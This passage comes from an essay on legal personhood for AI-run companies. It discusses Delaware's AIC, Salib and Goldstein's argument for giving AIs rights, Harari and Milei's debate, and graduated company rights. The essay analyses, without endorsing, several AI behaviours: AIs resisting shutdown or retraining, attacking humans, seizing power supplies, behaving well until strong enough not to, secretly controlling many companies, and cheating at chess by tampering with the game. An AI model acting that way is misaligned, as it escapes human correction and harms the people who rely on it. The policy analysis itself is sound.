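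Delaware's answer is to require the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. Chesterman doesn't reject company structures for AI systems outright, but would require financial security for possible harm, and any limit on liability would have to be transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about how much money must back the company. Cheap formation makes that amount crucial, because one operator can have 1,000 companies, and a victim can ordinarily collect only from the one that did the harm.

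Limited liability alone would attract few operators, since an ordinary LLC already provides it for $110 without a committee or compulsory logs. The AIC also protects against the argument that the agent was merely its owner's tool. That may be valuable to a large firm with a lot to lose, and a state might reasonably want such firms in its trial. But the AIC becomes less attractive as LLCs get cheaper. A legislature could change this by denying limited liability to the owners of agent-run companies that don't use the approved form. Courts would then have to decide how far an agent was really running each company, and an owner could obscure this by approving all of the agent's decisions without reading them.

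### Rights as a way to keep AIs peaceful

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a separate argument, based on AIs' incentives, for giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. Their aim is to protect humans, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Their proposal goes further than the A-corp, which they also helped to design, because the AI itself would hold these rights.

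They are concerned about AIs that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals differ from ours. A company that owns such an AI will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goal if either happens. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
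| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking earns 1,000 instead of nothing, and if it doesn't, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

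A treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right against shutdown would work, because it transfers value from humans to AIs without creating any. In their model, humans start with 5,000 in value. They would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and keep at least 3,000 for the arrangement to be worthwhile for themselves. That is possible with 5,000, but if humans started with 3,999, no transfer could meet both conditions.

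Both sides gain from trade. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side and courts enforce the contracts. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a successful attack. If an AI owns property, courts can also deter it with fines.

The model leaves out discounting, or valuing future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. I think this is too optimistic. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, so attacking is worth more. For trading to be worth more in their model, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per exchange. That condition is easy to meet if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, but much harder if they make a few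 large deals a year and the AI expects its developer to replace it soon.

Even if trade is worth more than war, AIs and humans each still do best to attack first if they expect the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept this but hope that granting AIs rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

The argument assumes a lot about what AIs want. An AI must have goals that more resources would help it achieve and keep pursuing them for a long time. It must also respond to incentives and want something humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many, so it always wants more computing power. Even if it is better than humans at maintaining servers, it may pay them to do that work so that it can use all its chips to look for primes.

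This arrangement fails if the AI is short of energy instead of chips, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. The argument also seems weak for an AI that could achieve its goal next month, since it would have no use for trade after that.

They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This is useful evidence about people, but it may not apply to AI agents, because people can't copy themselves and all need roughly the same things to live.

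Salib and Goldstein's argument gives little support to Delaware's AIC, whose profits belong to its human-controlled member, because an AI that earns nothing for its own goals has no stake in continued trade. *How to Count AIs* notes a similar difficulty with A-corps, whose human owners could take all the assets as dividends. It suggests owners might pay successful AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals. A company with no human shareholders, which Argentina's bill would allow, fits Salib and Goldstein's argument better.

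Nearly free companies could undermine the contracts on which this peace depends. In the model, a buyer who pays for goods gains 3. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gains 5, but a court reduces that to 2. If the buyer is an empty company that cost nothing to form, the court has nothing to seize, and the buyer again gains 5 by not paying. The seller could demand payment first, but then the buyer would have to trust the seller. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, partly because many coordinated copies could upset the incentives. An unlimited right to form companies could have a similar effect.

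### The rights that come with a company

Critics of a legal form often object that companies have rights as well as duties. An AI agent would not hold these rights itself, but it would decide how the company used them. Under US law, the main ones are:

| Area | What a company can do | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Claim First Amendment protection | Foreign companies operating abroad can't claim it |
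| Political spending | Spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates | Corporations can't donate directly to federal candidates |
| Courts | Sue, and insist on a fair hearing before losing property | It generally needs a lawyer in federal court |
| Property | Claim compensation if the government takes its property | The government can still tax and fine it |
| Searches | Object to unreasonable searches | It can't withhold records on the ground that they incriminate it |
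| Equal treatment | Challenge laws that treat it unfairly | It can't vote |

A company can't keep its agent's logs from prosecutors by claiming a right to silence, as a human suspect sometimes can. This limit is important for supervision.

An agent-run LLC with a human owner already has most of these rights, so a new legal form would change little for it. The rights of a company with no human behind it are less clear, because the Supreme Court has given different reasons for protecting companies. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court reasoned that speech can inform the public whoever the speaker is, which would favour a company with no humans in it. But in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about religious exemptions, it explained that companies have rights in order to protect the people connected with them. On that view, an ownerless company has a much weaker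 claim.

An operator could cheaply form 1,000 companies and have them all back the same measure, which could look like a broad movement. This wouldn't let the operator spend more on independent political advertising, since a single company can already spend as much as it likes. Donations are a bigger problem where the law limits how much each donor can give. New York used to treat each LLC as a separate individual donor, so property developers with dozens of LLCs could give many times the limit. In 2019 the state capped each LLC's donations at $5,000 a year and began attributing them to its members. That is sensible, but it wouldn't work for an LLC with no members.

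Lawsuits are harder to file in large numbers because each one involves court fees and usually a lawyer. But an operator with 1,000 companies could have them all threaten to sue, since an email costs almost nothing and some people will pay to avoid a dispute.

### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposed Argentina's plan in the Financial Times in June 2026, in answer to a column by President Milei. In Ratopati's translation of his article, *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari argues that companies run by AI could own property, hire workers, sue people and donate to political campaigns without any human taking responsibility. He says they might also be very good at finding loopholes, and cites research by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which advanced models that were losing to a strong chess program repeatedly cheated by tampering with the game.

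Harari's main concern, like Hoel and Aguirre's, is that an AI can't go to prison. Harari adds that an AI whose company faced bankruptcy might do anything to save the company, because the AI's existence would have no purpose without it.

Milei replied that courts already punish companies without jailing them. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation could deter an AI that "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He added that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody proposes abolishing companies because of it.

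Harari and Milei both assume that the AI cares whether its company survives. If it does, they could both be right at different times. The AI has a reason to be careful while the company is healthy, but a reason to gamble when the company is about to fail, because creditors will then bear most of any further loss. Human managers have the same incentives, though the risk of prison makes some gambles less attractive to them.

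If companies cost almost nothing, an agent may have little stake in any particular one. Milei's penalties then have little effect, because an agent with 1,000 companies can let one go bankrupt and carry on with the rest. It has no need to gamble to save a company, but it also has little reason to run one carefully. Milei suggested that AIs might be more cautious than humans because they can calculate the consequences of their actions precisely, but precision doesn't make an agent cautious if somebody else bears those consequences. The charger shop's agent could therefore calculate correctly and still keep selling.

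Harari also compares AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company, which burned the city of Jayakarta in 1619, built Batavia in its place and governed much of what is now Indonesia. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the Company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand to trade only with it. Harari fears that legal personality could eventually produce "AI states" in which companies without people rule humans.

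This history gives good reason to worry about companies that govern, but less reason to worry about who manages them. Humans ran the Dutch East India Company, and the possibility of prison didn't stop them. The Dutch government had given the Company a trade monopoly and the power to wage war, which nobody proposes to give an AIC. The comparison therefore supports keeping AI-run companies out of government more than keeping them out of ordinary trade.

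### Whether AI-run companies could become too powerful

An AI-run company could gain much influence without governing anyone. If such companies succeed, they could own much of the economy, and people might gradually lose control of it even if no company broke the law.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few firms that own the leading AI systems. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record.

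The comparison with the present is fair, and A-corps have human owners who would receive much of the wealth. But the reply relies on voters to restrain companies that may be spending heavily to influence those voters. The reply would be more convincing if the A-corp proposal also limited political spending.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. They argue that A-corps would at least keep the AI's wealth where courts could see and seize it, and that other A-corps would have a reason to defend the legal system they profit from. The second protection depends on the other A-corps being independent. If one AI secretly ran 1,000 of them, those 1,000 would not act as a check on it.

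Salib and Goldstein argue that growing wealth need not lead to violence. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 40 percent to each side, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. But wealth can change the odds of winning. If the AIs had a 90 percent chance, war would be worth 72 percent to them, and they would accept peace only if they got at least that much. Humans could avoid a war and still end up with 28 percent of resources or less.

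New York's 1811 law on manufacturing companies capped each one's capital at $100,000. Such a cap would do little if an operator could form another company for less than a penny. A modern limit would have to apply to the combined capital of all companies under the same control. This would be difficult for companies with no owner to trace, but they may most need a limit because they never have to pay dividends and have no owner whose death would divide up their wealth.

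### Companies that people can sue, with few rights of their own

Carla Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, proposes a position between full company rights and no legal status, in which a company's rights depend on how it uses software. A company that merely uses AI as a tool would keep the rights companies have now. One that is almost fully autonomous, and may have no human owner, might only be able to buy insurance and be sued. Its legal personality would exist to protect the people who deal with it.

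This is appealing, but a company could hardly trade with so few rights. It has to own money to pay for insurance, and it needs to be able to enforce its contracts. Otherwise, a supplier could take its payment for 500 chargers and send nothing, or its insurer could wrongly refuse to pay for a fire. A legislature could solve that last problem by letting victims claim directly from the insurer, as Wisconsin does for accidents, but the company would still need ordinary commercial rights to stay in business.

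Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They argue that contracts are useless without property rights, protection from deliberate harm and a fair hearing. They would still deny AIs any right to improve themselves, as well as comprehensive privacy rights, which could hide dangerous new abilities. They make no strong prediction about political rights, noting that foreign companies and immigrants can often trade securely without them.

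A workable compromise would let an AI-run company own property, trade and defend itself in court, but not spend money on politics or form other companies without a human's approval. The restriction on forming companies is especially useful if incorporation is cheap, because otherwise one approved company could create thousands more.

Courts might strike down the restriction on political spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot make companies give up political speech in return for the advantages of the corporate form. A company with a human owner could rely on that ruling, but an ownerless company would have a weaker case if the Court treated company rights as a way of protecting people.

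Operators could also avoid all these restrictions by having an agent run an ordinary LLC, which would keep its full rights. Graduated rights would work only if the law applied them to every company that AI actually controls, regardless of its paperwork, and courts would find such control hard to establish. The rules would be easier to enforce on ownerless companies, since a state could refuse to recognise an LLC without a human owner unless it registered under the restricted form.

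Reyes suggests that an autonomous company should be able to buy insurance, but a company with too few assets to pay a judgment has little reason to do so unless the law requires it. With adequate compulsory insurance, this position could hold even when forming a company costs almost nothing, because the amount a victim could collect would no longer depend on how the operator had divided the business among companies.
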